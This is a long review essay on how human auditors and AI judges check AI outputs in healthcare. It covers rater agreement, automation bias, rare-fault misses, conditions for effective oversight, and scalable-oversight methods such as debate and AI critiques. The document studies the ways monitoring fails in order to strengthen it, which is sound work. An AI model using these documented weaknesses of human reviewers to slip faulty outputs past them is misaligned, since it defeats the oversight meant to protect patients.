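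The rubric's wording may also explain the boundaries scores. Level 2 combines two faults, the lack of a disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. Level 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and, where warranted, a recommendation to seek professional care. If a chatbot recommends seeing a therapist but doesn't diagnose anything or say that it is an AI, its response fits half of each level, so one rater could reasonably give it a 2 and another a 4.

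The paper describes Expert C as the rater who saw the most potential harm, but on the printed scale 5 means no foreseeable harm. Expert C's average severity score of 4.73 would then be the mildest of the three.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result with an earlier version of VERA-MH. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and AI-played users, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Their answers on a 30-item form determined the rating on each of the five dimensions. Alpha was 0.77, and all three raters agreed on 336 of the 450 ratings (74.7%). Pairs of raters agreed about 83% of the time.

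The remaining disagreements were often serious. In 27.5% of the pairs that disagreed, one clinician chose "Best Practice" and the other "High Potential for Harm". A single rubric item can decide the rating, which makes such reversals easy. Profession seems to have affected the ratings too. Each trio had one psychologist and two counsellors or therapists, and the psychologist was the outlier in only 7 of 113 two-to-one splits, compared with about 38 expected by chance.

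All the raters worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed VERA-MH. Bentley and colleagues also work for the company and hold equity in it. They acknowledge that the raters' shared employer, with its common procedures and risk guidelines, may have inflated agreement.

| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Three psychiatrists with differing outlooks | Six psychologists, counsellors and therapists from one company |
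| Material | 360 single responses on many conditions | 90 conversations on suicide risk |
| Scale | Eight factors, each scored 1 to 5 | Five dimensions, four categories, 30 items |
| Training | One 90-minute session | Training and calibration, then feedback after every 30 conversations |
| Alpha, all questions together | 0.147 | 0.77 |

The 30-item form may not explain the difference between the two studies, because they differ in every row of the table. Belli and colleagues say that breaking the rubric into single questions made clinicians more consistent, but every clinician in the validation study used the form, so there is no comparison group.

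The two studies also differ in how varied their material was. Agreement statistics of this kind rise when some cases are plainly good and others plainly bad. Bentley's raters put 31% of ratings in the best category and 24% in the most harmful one. Rater A in the other study averaged between 3.8 and 4.4 out of 5 on every factor, which left little variation for raters to agree on.

The VERA-MH rubric also settles in advance the value judgement that divided Experts A and C. It lists a failure to remind users that they are talking to an AI as suboptimal, so a rater only has to check whether the reminder is there. The high alpha therefore shows that colleagues could apply the standard consistently, but not whether other clinicians would accept it.

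A controlled test would draw auditors from one pool, assign them at random to one rubric or the other, and give both groups the same cases and the same hours of training. It would also include seeded cases, to find out whether the more consistent group caught more faults.

### What a raw percentage leaves out

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a much larger exercise. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners supported the work over several months. Not all of them rated responses, since some wrote ideal responses or gave general advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses on serious mental health situations, and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was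 desirable.

OpenAI does not give the share of responses that the raters found desirable, so nobody can correct the agreement figure for chance. That correction mattered in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026). Where physicians judged most of a model's answers incorrect, their raw agreement was high but their chance-corrected agreement was lower. OpenAI's percentage also does not show how many clinicians judged each response, or whether they disagreed about dangerous responses or harmless ones. The comparison between models is more reliable, provided the same clinicians rated both, because a strict rater is strict with both models.

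In HealthBench, OpenAI's medical evaluation, physicians marked whether AI responses met specific criteria, such as seeking missing context. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Nearly all cases had exactly two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, so raw agreement was about 77.5%. Since 77% of the judgements were passes, they would agree about 65% of the time by chance, which puts kappa at roughly 0.37. The two annotators in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* also agreed on 77.5% of their labels, but their kappa was 0.58.

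Higher agreement on medical criteria is possible. The two physicians in *LiveMedBench* (2026) reached a macro F1 of 0.89, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to criteria met and not met. HealthBench's physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme. But two people are a very small panel, and their high agreement may be due more to that particular pair than to the criteria.

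### Noise or professional judgement

Psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, uses the word "noise" for unwanted variation in judgements of the same problem. A noise audit measures it by giving many professionals identical cases. In Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*, Kahneman recalls asking insurance underwriters to price the same realistic cases, and asking executives how far two underwriters would differ. The executives expected about 10%. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference was 55% among underwriters and 43% among the staff who settle claims. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* cites a study of court sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

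On this view, an organiser should reduce disagreement with clearer criteria, better training and more independent judgements per case. If errors are random and independent, averaging n judgements divides the typical error by √n, so using four auditors halves it. In an interview reproduced in Conversable Economist's *bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), Kahneman says that averaging the judgements of twelve underwriters would eliminate the noise, though by this formula about 29% of it would remain. He adds that averaging does not reduce bias, the error that all the underwriters share.

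Jafari and colleagues reject this approach for mental health. Averaging Expert A's 4 and Expert C's 2 gives a 3, a verdict neither psychiatrist holds, and adding raters only measures that compromise more precisely. They also doubt that longer calibration would help, because experts who talk until they agree may be conforming to the group. As Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) similarly argues that reasonable disagreement among its three experts is evidence against treating expert labels as ground truth.

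The HealthBench analysis fits neither account well. If physicians disagreed about how strict to be, some would pass far more responses than others. But differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. The criterion being judged explained 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the other 81.8% to the individual case and mostly interpret it as noise. However, their model had no term for the quality of each response, so this share must also include real differences in quality.

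Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question was vague or left out context, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the question was complete but the medicine itself was uncertain. The psychiatrists' interviews support this, since Expert B described having to imagine the person receiving each response, and two raters may imagine different people. An organiser can remove some of this disagreement by giving auditors the patient's age, medical history and current drugs, if the system had them too, but missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

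### How to tell the two apart

The most direct way to tell noise from stable disagreement is to give an auditor the same case twice, weeks apart, without telling her. If she changes her verdict for no reason, the change is noise. If she and a colleague each repeat their own verdicts and still differ, their disagreement is stable.

Suppose each auditor has a settled view of every case but slips at random, equally often on all of them. Let s be the share of repeated cases on which an auditor gives the same verdict twice, and b the share of cases on which two auditors agree. Auditors with the same settled view will agree as often as one auditor agrees with herself, s. Auditors with opposite views will agree only when exactly one of them slips, which happens with probability 1 − s. The share d of cases on which their settled views differ is then:

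d = (s − b) / (2s − 1)

Two pharmacists might agree on 74% of cases. If each repeats her own verdict on 90% of cases, then d, the share of cases on which their stable verdicts differ, is 0.16 / 0.80, or 20%, and these stable differences cause most of the disagreement. If each repeats only 76% of her verdicts, d is about 4%, and nearly all the disagreement is noise. The calculation fails if auditors remember their first verdicts.

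Neither the psychiatrists nor the HealthBench physicians judged any case twice. Studies of pathologists, which Borgohain and Mariathas cite, suggest that self-agreement can be low. Pathologists who saw the same breast biopsy again repeated their diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, 53% of the time. In a separate study, agreement on atypia was 48%. The two measures are not identical, but they are close enough to suggest that much of the disagreement about those slides is noise.

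A non-clinical study suggests the opposite. Annotators for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again in reversed order after a long delay. Every repeat rating was within one point of the same annotator's first rating, while different annotators were within one point of each other in only 78% to 84% of comparisons.

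Two auditors may disagree consistently because at least one of them is misreading the rubric. To check, the organiser can show both auditors the relevant clause and ask each to explain their judgement. If a clearer clause makes them agree on new cases, the wording caused the disagreement. If both understand the clause but one thinks it is wrong, they differ in professional judgement, and somebody has to choose a standard or record both.

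Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts declare their clinical outlook before they start rating. This would also make their explanation testable, because if it is right, raters who share an outlook should agree with one another more than with other raters. They could not test this in their study because it had only one psychiatrist for each outlook and the interviews came after the ratings, so they could not separate the effect of an outlook from one person's habits.

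## How a single auditor reviews a case, and why errors are missed

An auditor who knows exactly what counts as a fault can still miss one. Whether she does depends largely on the order in which she reads the question, the system's answer and the evidence for it, how rare faults are, and how much time she has.

### One review, step by step

Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks which painkiller to use for a sore knee. The service recommends ibuprofen and cites a hospital guideline. A pharmacist could review the answer in six steps:

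1. She reads the question and whatever the service knew about the patient, with the answer still hidden, so that the answer cannot steer her reading of the case.
2. She records her own judgement, in this case paracetamol and a warning about bleeding. This guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first opinion one meets.
3. She opens the answer and the passage it cites. The guideline may be newer than her own knowledge, or it may not support what the service claims.
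4. She compares the answer with her note and with each question in the rubric, looking for what is missing as well as what is wrong.
5. She chooses a verdict before she sees any other auditor's, so that she does not simply join a majority.
6. She writes down the reason, naming the sentence at fault and the rubric question it fails. This makes it harder to approve answers out of habit and gives an adjudicator something to check.

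According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, in which they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. Recording a judgement first mainly guards against errors of commission, but it also helps with omission, because reviewers who have just written down a warning can more easily notice that the machine did not give it. For the last step, *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends that reviewers justify a decision in their own words. A ticked box would not show whether the pharmacist had read the guideline.

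The procedure fails when the auditor and the system make the same mistake. *What's the Difference?* (Mentzou, 2026) describes an experiment in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour in a tissue sample. When the AI's recommendation matched a pathologist's wrong estimate, it reinforced the error, an effect the experimenters called "false confirmation". Similarly, a pharmacist who remembers an outdated dose limit will be more confident of it after reading the same limit in the system's answer. Another auditor, preferably one with different training, has a better chance of catching the mistake.

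### When the output itself is under review

Diagnostic software can withhold its suggestion until the doctor has decided, but an auditor must eventually read the output because she is judging it. For a short factual question, the organiser can still withhold the output until she has written her own answer, as in the steps above. Writing her own summary of an eighty-page contract, however, would take as long as doing the task without the system, and a comforting reply to a distressed user has no single correct version. For these outputs, she can at least begin by listing the points that any acceptable version must contain, such as the contract's termination clause or a suicide helpline number.

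The organiser can also hide the information around the output, including the system's confidence score, its explanation of its answer, any automated grade and the reason the case entered the queue. Auditors may look harder for a fault if they know that a filter marked the case as risky, and read less carefully if they know that it did not. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual article on software security, applies the same idea to AI-written code that controls logins or encryption. The human reviewer reads the code and forms a view before seeing the AI's rationale for it.

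### What judging first achieves

Ghanem treats the reviewer's independence from the machine as something an organisation can measure and lose. His measure compares how often a reviewer misses the system's own faults with how often she misses faults that someone else planted:

coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the system's own faults / miss rate on independently planted faults

A ratio of 1 means that the reviewer's misses are independent of the system's faults. If a pharmacist misses 30% of planted faults and 45% of the system's own, the ratio is 1.5. With full review of the 100,000 weekly answers in the running example, she would miss 450 of the 1,000 harmful ones, compared with 300 if the ratio were 1. A high ratio could also arise because the planted faults were cruder than the real ones and easier to spot.

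Ghanem hypothesizes that the ratio will be higher when reviewers see the machine's verdict before they record their own. He cites indirect support, including experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide before seeing it.

A clinical trial found no benefit in having doctors form their own diagnosis before seeing an AI system's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, assigned 70 American doctors to see the AI's diagnosis either before or after forming their own. Those who saw it first scored 85% on written cases and those who saw it afterwards scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. Doctors working without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who saw it afterwards.

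The result is limited evidence about auditing. The AI scored 87% on its own, so a doctor who relied on it would usually gain. An auditor's job is to catch the cases where the AI is wrong, and the trial did not report on those separately. The trial was also designed to detect a difference of about 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

The study did find a different problem with judging first. The doctors in that group typed their assessment into the system before it gave its own. In a sample of 29 of their cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An auditor who consults an AI assistant should therefore keep her draft verdict out of the prompt, because the AI may repeat it and she may mistake that for independent agreement.

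In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each recorded answers to 16 questions. For each question, they then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA with its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

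In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician had committed to a correct answer and CORA's was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 17 of these cases (35%). They did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that at least one cited source supported CORA's answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they saw no support. The citations may not have caused all of this difference, because physicians who were already persuaded may have read the sources more generously. Still, an auditor has good reason to check whether a cited passage applies to the patient, not only whether it is on the right subject.

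Auditors who record a judgement before seeing the machine's answer may still defer to it, but an organiser can see which judgements they changed and send those cases to a second auditor. Most changes will be improvements, as they were for Chanda's physicians, who corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

### How strongly wrong advice pulls

Much of the modern concern about human oversight goes back to experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen on risk scores used in American courts. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), they asked online participants to predict how defendants would behave if released before trial. Participants who saw a statistical risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they could not tell how accurate they or the score had been. The score also raised their estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white ones.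 In a follow-up that added loan applications, participants did not adjust how much they relied on the model based on how well it performed. The experiments show how untrained people use a score, since the participants were not judges or loan officers.

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) registered a plan for a trial to measure automation bias among physicians using ChatGPT, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants, all registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had planted errors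 in three of the six.

Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9%, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Three of the six cases were the same for both groups, so the loss on the altered cases was probably about twice as large. Participants could choose whether to use the advice, and about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

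The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so part of the gap may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline without advice. Wrong recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below that baseline, which means they misled people who would otherwise have been right.

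People do not defer to advice only because they trust machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and other researchers in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice reduced accuracy under either label. Hiding that a machine produced an answer would therefore do little to protect an auditor.

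A follow-up trial suggests that a warning about the particular case can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases using advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors in three. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher. The interval, from 1.4 to 13.9, is consistent with a very small effect, and because the same group saw both the benchmark figure and the traffic light, the trial cannot separate their effects.

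### Whether adding a person improves the result

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combinations did beat people working alone, so the shortfall arises mostly where the AI was better and people wrongly overrode it.

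The prospects were better where people outperformed the AI, according to MIT Sloan. This fits the running example. The service is right more often than the auditor, so she adds value when her flag leads to a second look instead of replacing the service's answer.

The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled date from January 2020 to June 2023, so few can have used systems like today's. They also measured the accuracy of joint decisions. An auditor who catches the one lethal dose in a thousand answers may be worth having even if she slightly lowers average accuracy, but she would be rated a failure by that measure.

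### Whether experts resist better

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists did their normal kind of work. They rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

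| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience more than doubled the share of correct ratings under wrong advice, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right.

Other studies find much less bias among experts. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed 37 user studies and found that they contradict one another. Even among studies in which a person accepts or rejects a system's single suggestion, one found automation bias among domain experts and another did not. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute the contradictions to poorly described tasks, artificial settings and too little testing with the people who would use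 the system. They also report that experts depend less on a system's explanations because they can often judge from the raw data. This could explain why experts show weaker bias on their own kind of task. If so, their advantage will shrink when an auditor cannot see the patient's record.

A randomised trial with pathologists supports the more optimistic view. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), AI assistance raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of about 2.5. Adopting a wrong AI answer made pathologists less accurate in only 12 observations (0.2%).

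That percentage counts all observations made with AI help, including the many in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. Chanda's physicians would look almost immune by the same measure, since their 17 harmful reversals are only 2.3% of all 736 decisions, but they are 35% of the 48 in which such a reversal was possible. The 2.3% describes the overall damage with a system of that accuracy, while the 35% is more informative for an organiser who wants to know whether auditors will catch the system's errors. Wrong advice made up 30% of the main set in Dratsch's experiment, so the large effects it found are a poor guide to how much harm a better system would cause in practice.

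### Why rare faults are easier to miss

People who search for something miss a larger share of it when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Their volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to airport baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

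Searchers who rarely find anything tend to give up sooner on each image. They also demand stronger evidence before they report a target. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that this higher threshold, rather than a weaker ability to tell targets from harmless objects, could explain the extra misses when targets are rare. Searchers also raised fewer false alarms under those conditions. Several attempts to correct the threshold failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked.

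The effect also occurs among professionals at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

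The tendency to miss rare faults could be weaker in text than in images, because a rubric makes the auditor answer the same questions about every case, so she cannot stop as early as someone glancing over an X-ray. It could also be stronger, because many faults in text are omissions, and nothing on the page draws the eye to them. The closest test on text is *Hacking the Human* (2018), in which Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock had participants process 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Spotting a malicious email is a different task from checking a drug dose, so an organiser can expect auditors to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, but cannot use this study to estimate how much larger.

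If it does carry over, a sensitivity measured in a training session where half the answers are faulty will be too optimistic. If the mammography figures applied to the 20 harmful answers in the random sample of 2,000, auditors would be expected to catch about 18 based on the training session, but would catch 14. The problem gets worse as AI systems improve, because faults become rarer.

Routing can partly offset this by raising the share of harmful answers among those reviewed, which was 12% in the mixed sample described earlier. Auditors see that rate throughout only if the organiser shuffles marked and unmarked answers together without labels, because the rate in a separate pile of unmarked answers would be only about 0.2%. Seeded cases raise the rate in the same way.

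### Time pressure and fatigue

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches that let them concentrate on borderline cases or on the system's known weaknesses. This is sensible when there is too little time to check everything, but the auditor then replaces the organiser's sample with her own, which can't be used to calculate a fault rate.

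*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI help generally improved pathologists' performance, but wrong advice overturned correct independent assessments at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it appeared to make the resulting errors more severe. Mentzou reports that time pressure weakened false confirmation. This may be because hurried pathologists paid less attention to whether the AI agreed with them.

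People also defer more as an output becomes harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. An auditor with six minutes can check a dose in a formulary in one minute, but she may not have time to trace a claim through three clinical trials. If an organiser sets the same time limit for every case, the most complicated answers will therefore get the weakest review.

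Attention also fades with time on the task. In Norman Mackworth's wartime experiments, people who watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps missed more of them after the first half-hour. Reading medical answers is less monotonous, so the decline may be slower. An organiser can check for this decline by putting the cases in random order and comparing the share flagged at the start and end of each session. If it falls steadily, the sessions are too long.

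Tiredness causes some lapses, but people also stop checking a system that is usually right, according to a review by Parasuraman and Manzey that Ghanem cites. Both experts and novices did this, and training and instructions did little to prevent it. People became watchful again when the system's reliability varied.

### Does required oversight give false assurance?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued from this kind of evidence that they share two flaws. First, people mostly cannot do what the policies ask, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because a human appears to be in control. Having an overseer also shifts blame from the agency and the vendor to whoever was on duty, which is close to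 Htin's "liability sponge" argument.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before using it. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, raises a milder form of the same concern. It says that keeping a human in the loop assumes reviewers are effective and consistent, which is not always true.

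Defenders of oversight reply that it fails because of bad conditions and can succeed when conditions are good. Sterz and colleagues, as summarised by Faas and colleagues, say that an overseer is effective if and only if she has the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over her own actions and the motivation to do the job properly. A pharmacist whose flag nobody acts on lacks the power to intervene, and one at the end of a twelve-hour shift may lack control over her own actions.

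This reply accepts much of Green's premise. It also shows that the studies of automation bias do not prove oversight hopeless, because many of them put people in just the conditions that Sterz and colleagues would call inadequate. But a list of requirements becomes false assurance of its own if nobody checks whether the auditors meet it. Ghanem therefore attaches an indicator to each of his conditions for human review:

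| Condition | What the auditor needs | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The ability to do the task unaided, kept up through practice | Share of seeded faults caught without AI help |
| Time | More time than a competent reviewer needs for the case | Median review time against time available; length of the queue |
| Information | The evidence, its origin and the system's uncertainty | Missing fields in decision records |
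| Judgement before verdict | A recorded view before the machine's recommendation appears | Share of decisions with such a record; rate of disagreement |
| Vigilance | Varying reliability and seeded faults | Share of seeded faults caught over time; overrides compared with the system's error rate |

He adds that the organisation must keep reviewers separate from the team that builds or runs the system, and ensure that someone can halt it.

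The auditor first records her own view of the case, then sees everything, including the system's recommendation and its uncertainty. This order meets two conditions that seem to conflict: that she be told how uncertain the system is, and that she judge the case before seeing its recommendation.

An auditor can satisfy some of the indicators without reviewing anything. If she types "looks fine" into the first box of every case, the record will show a judgement before each verdict. The rate of disagreement is harder to fake. Ghanem argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing, but this inference requires enough cases. If 1% of answers contain errors, even a perfect auditor would find nothing to flag in 100 random answers about 37% of the time. Over 500 answers that chance is below 1%, so a record without any flags is good evidence that she has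 stopped checking.

Ghanem's article reports no experiment, and its five conditions come from research on software, aviation and other automated work. The conditions have some support individually, but nobody has shown that a panel meeting all five catches more faults than one that doesn't. Ghanem also predicts that, at high volumes, auditing a sample will catch more errors than requiring a person to approve every action. He says this would be refuted if approvers kept up their catch rate as the volume rose. An organiser with 100,000 answers a week could test this by giving some auditors a short queue and others a long one, with the same seeded faults in both.

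## Using AI help when auditors cannot check the work alone

Even an attentive auditor cannot reliably check some outputs because they are too long, too technical or too persuasive. A lawyer with an hour to spare cannot compare every clause of an eighty-page contract with its AI summary. A pharmacist may not know enough statistics to tell whether three cited trials support a claim. A fluent answer full of plausible details can seem right to anyone who cannot check it independently. Adding more auditors with the same limits does little to solve this problem.

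Researchers in scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, look for ways to use AI to help people supervise systems whose work they cannot reliably judge alone. An AI assistant can split an answer into claims, critique it, argue both sides in a debate, or apply the panel's rubric itself.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Splitting turns one hard judgement into several easier ones. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, describe an assistant built at Google DeepMind to check single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. It works in five steps:

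1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence on each claim.
3. It selects quotations from the useful sources.
4. It writes out its reasoning about each claim.
5. It rates each claim, and then the whole sentence.

The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, took the most common rating, and used the share of runs that gave that rating as a confidence score. On 1,918 sentences with known answers, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time, while online workers without help averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and the workers' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using the workers' verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the workers could also see the search results and quotations, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

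Workers who saw the assistant's explanation, confidence and verdict as well as the evidence relied on the assistant too much. As workers got better at the task with practice, the evidence alone stopped helping, and help that steered them more towards an answer made them less accurate. An organiser should therefore show auditors the evidence without the verdict, and keep measuring whether it helps.

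The auditor still has to decide whether each quotation supports its claim and whether the claims together make a safe answer. Suppose the service recommends ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin. It may be true that ibuprofen relieves joint pain, that pharmacies sell it without a prescription, and that the hospital guideline lists it for sore knees. The answer is still dangerous because it leaves out the risk of bleeding, and checking each claim will not reveal that omission.

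### AI-written critiques

In a critique, the assistant lists possible faults in the output, including omissions, ideally with the passage or source that shows each one. The auditor records her own view before opening the critique, then checks each alleged fault to decide whether it is real and how serious it is. She also has to identify any faults the critique missed.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes this kind of help for the volunteers who rate fact-checking notes on the social network X, partly to keep them from approving a note just because it sounds persuasive. The evidence on critiques is mixed. Jain and colleagues report that in 2024 OpenAI's critique-writing model, CriticGPT, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

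A shared critique may also make auditors' verdicts more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small feasibility study in which four people read the same AI-written critique of a research paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With one paper and four raters, the narrower range could be due to chance. Still, auditors on a panel who read the same critique may overlook the same fault. To reduce this risk, an organiser can collect a first verdict before showing the critique, or show it to only some of the auditors.

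### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers over several rounds, and a person decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. For an audit, one copy could argue that the service's answer is safe and the other that it is not. The auditor then decides whether the second copy has found a real fault or the first has given a real defence, and she can check the sources they cite.

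Early results depended on who was debating. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people argued about a story that the judges had not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for one answer, right or wrong. When AI models of the time were the experts, judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after consultancy, a difference that could be chance. This was partly because the models were poor at arguing for wrong answers.

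Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) later ran a larger study with more capable models, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruiting 507 people online across five experiments. The topics were ten little-known technologies, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In the debate experiment, each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy experiment, where one copy argued for a single answer and participants could question it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

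The improvement after debate is unlikely to be due to chance, but the debate group also started lower than the consultancy group. Its final accuracy was only about nine points higher, and with fewer than 100 people in each group, chance could explain that gap. Its final accuracy of 57.6% is also not far above guessing, and no panel could rely on verdicts that are wrong two times in five.

Participants' confidence was more useful. Among people who judged debates alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% chose correctly. Of those who were at least 85% confident, 75.0% chose correctly, but they made up only 27.6% of the total. An organiser could use confidence to decide which verdicts need an expert, though a quarter of the confident verdicts would still be wrong.

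An AI model is not a dependable replacement for the human judge. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Debate may also become less effective as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best but success in all four declined as the supervised system grew stronger.

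Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have domain experts verify them, and each debate concerned a single factual point. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, and its judges had only the arguments, not the underlying articles. An auditor who can open the hospital guideline may do better than the people in either experiment.

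### An AI judge that applies the panel's rubric

An AI judge can answer the rubric's questions for all 100,000 weekly answers, which no panel could do. VERA-MH, the suicide-risk test described earlier, uses an AI judge that answers one rubric question at a time. In early versions, Belli and colleagues gave the judge the whole rubric at once, but could not tell why it had chosen a rating.

Bentley and colleagues compared the judge with their clinicians on the same 90 conversations. Krippendorff's alpha between the judge and the clinicians' consensus was 0.81 with GPT-4o as the judge, and between 0.77 and 0.82 with three other models. The clinicians' alpha with one another was 0.77. GPT-4o's higher alpha does not show that it is better than a clinician, because a consensus of three people removes some of their individual slips and is easier to match than any one of them. When the researchers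 counted GPT-4o as an extra rater alongside the clinicians, alpha was 0.76.

The overall figure also doesn't show that each judge misrated between 15% and 23% of the most serious faults. When the clinicians' consensus was "High Potential for Harm", Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same rating 77.4% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 84.9% of the time, with the other two judges in between.

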